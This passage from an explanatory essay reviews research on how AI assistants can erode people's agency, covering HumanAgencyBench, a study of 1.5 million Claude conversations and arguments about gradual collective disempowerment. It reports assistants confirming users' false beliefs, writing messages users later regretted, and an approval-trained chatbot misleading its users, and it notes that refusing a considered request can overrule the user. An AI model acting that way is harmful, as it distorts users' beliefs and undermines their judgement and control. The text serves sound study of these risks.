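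Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to score some of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The model may be a reasonable judge, but people do not share one idea of what supports their agency.

The test of important decisions shows why, because a model that refuses to choose Nadia's degree after she has thought about it and asked would be overruling her. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that nobody should rely on a present-day model for such a choice after one short exchange. That reason concerns the model's competence, so it would no longer hold if models became better judges. They describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from maximising its scores. The benchmark covers only single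 replies to invented users, so it cannot show what happens to a real person.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations. They looked for three risks:

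- **Reality distortion.** The user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that their colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over actions that express their values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

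Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would still include 76,000 such cases.

The risk varied widely by subject. The classifier found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, so an overall average understates the risk in the other three subjects.

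These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, then came back to say they regretted it and the words weren't theirs. Most people who regret a message probably don't return to tell the chatbot, so the true rates could be higher.

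They could also be lower. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, the mistakes alone would exceed the reported rate. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "severe" would count as within one level when the human had said "moderate". Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

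In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and many of those users had expressed regret.

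Training a chatbot on these ratings could therefore teach it to take over people's judgements, much as training on approval taught Williams and colleagues' chatbot to mislead its simulated users. Sharma and colleagues checked a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings but did little to reduce the problem.

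The risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The data don't show whether this happened because the models changed, because users came to trust them with more personal problems, or because different people were leaving ratings.

### What people can do without the assistant

A person can get excellent help in every conversation and still become less able to manage alone. Sharma and colleagues count this as disempowerment only if the lost skill is one that people need to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By that standard, someone who can no longer tell whether a friend is treating them badly has lost something important, while a sailor with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has not.

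Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, want to judge assistants by how much understanding and skill their users keep, as well as by the tasks the assistants complete. An assistant may improve a report but leave its writer understanding the subject less. The paper cites research in which people put less thought into work they did with AI, or relied on it when they shouldn't have. But putting less thought into a task doesn't necessarily mean losing the skill to do it. A driver using a satnav thinks less about the route, but may still be able to read a map.

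To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the assistant. Suppose they give an assistant to a random half of a class. During the course, the students who have it score 80 on their assignments and the others score 70. On a final exam without it, the students who had used it score 55 and the others 68. Researchers who looked only at the assignments would miss that the assistant's users had learned less. They would need a later test to find out whether those students catch up.

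None of the studies above included such a test. HumanAgencyBench had no real users, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation. Ellis and colleagues' participants worked alone before they used the assistants but not afterwards, so the study cannot show what they learned or forgot.

An objective based on power does not automatically give a machine a reason to teach. If the machine will always be there, a goal that Nadia can reach with its help counts as much as one she can reach alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small, constant risk that it will break down and start acting at random. It would then have a reason to prepare her for that. How much it taught her would depend on the risk the designers chose, and if they set the risk too high, the machine might insist on lessons she has good reason to skip.

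Ding and colleagues instead propose that the assistant track a person's abilities over time, using sensors, wearable devices and long-term memory. It could then tell whether an old man who missed his medicine had forgotten it or decided not to take it, which call for different help. The assistant would need his consent, and he could correct its model of him. But an assistant that monitors him this closely also learns how to influence him, which could threaten the autonomy the monitoring is meant to protect.

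### Losing influence together

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without a sudden takeover. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems would outcompete people in more and more of the roles that keep the economy and culture running. As those systems came to depend less on people, they would become harder for people to keep in line with human values.

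People could lose autonomy even if each assistant did exactly what its user asked. Suppose a company loses £100,000 for every day its staff are on strike. The staff each use an assistant to work faster, and they are happy with it. Eventually the company can do 90% of the work without them, and a day's strike costs it only £10,000. The staff have lost most of their bargaining power, even though no assistant has disobeyed or deceived anyone.

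Sharma and colleagues add a stage before machines replace people, in which people who work with AI outcompete those who work alone. In one of their examples, someone who loves a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it. The comment does not say what they think. If thousands of residents did this, the council would receive many well-written comments and learn little about what residents wanted.

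One objection is that people's influence does not rest only on their usefulness. Pensioners have votes and legal rights whether or not anyone needs their labour. A defender of the argument can reply that laws protect people only as long as officials enforce them, and that officials may be less willing to do so when they no longer depend on the public for work or taxes. Experiments on chatbots can't show how much of people's influence comes from being needed, because that is a question about politics and history.

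AI could also increase the influence of people who now have little. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might use an assistant to challenge an eviction, and residents might use one to understand a 400-page planning document. But landlords and developers will have assistants too, possibly better ones. Whether the tenant gains influence depends on whether AI reduces the landlord's advantage.

Having assistants serve people's preferences over complete futures, as supporters of Russell's approach might suggest, would not necessarily prevent the loss of collective influence, because each person's share in causing it is tiny. Suppose a million people each gain £1,000 from handing over some of their work, and each handover costs everyone a tenth of a penny in lost influence. Each handover then costs the million people £1,000 in total but costs the person who makes it almost nothing, so an assistant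 that serves one user will recommend it. If all million do it, each gains £1,000 and loses £1,000, and any further loss leaves everybody worse off. As with the neighbours and their flashy cars, they would need an agreement that covers all of them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control of the institutions that could make one.
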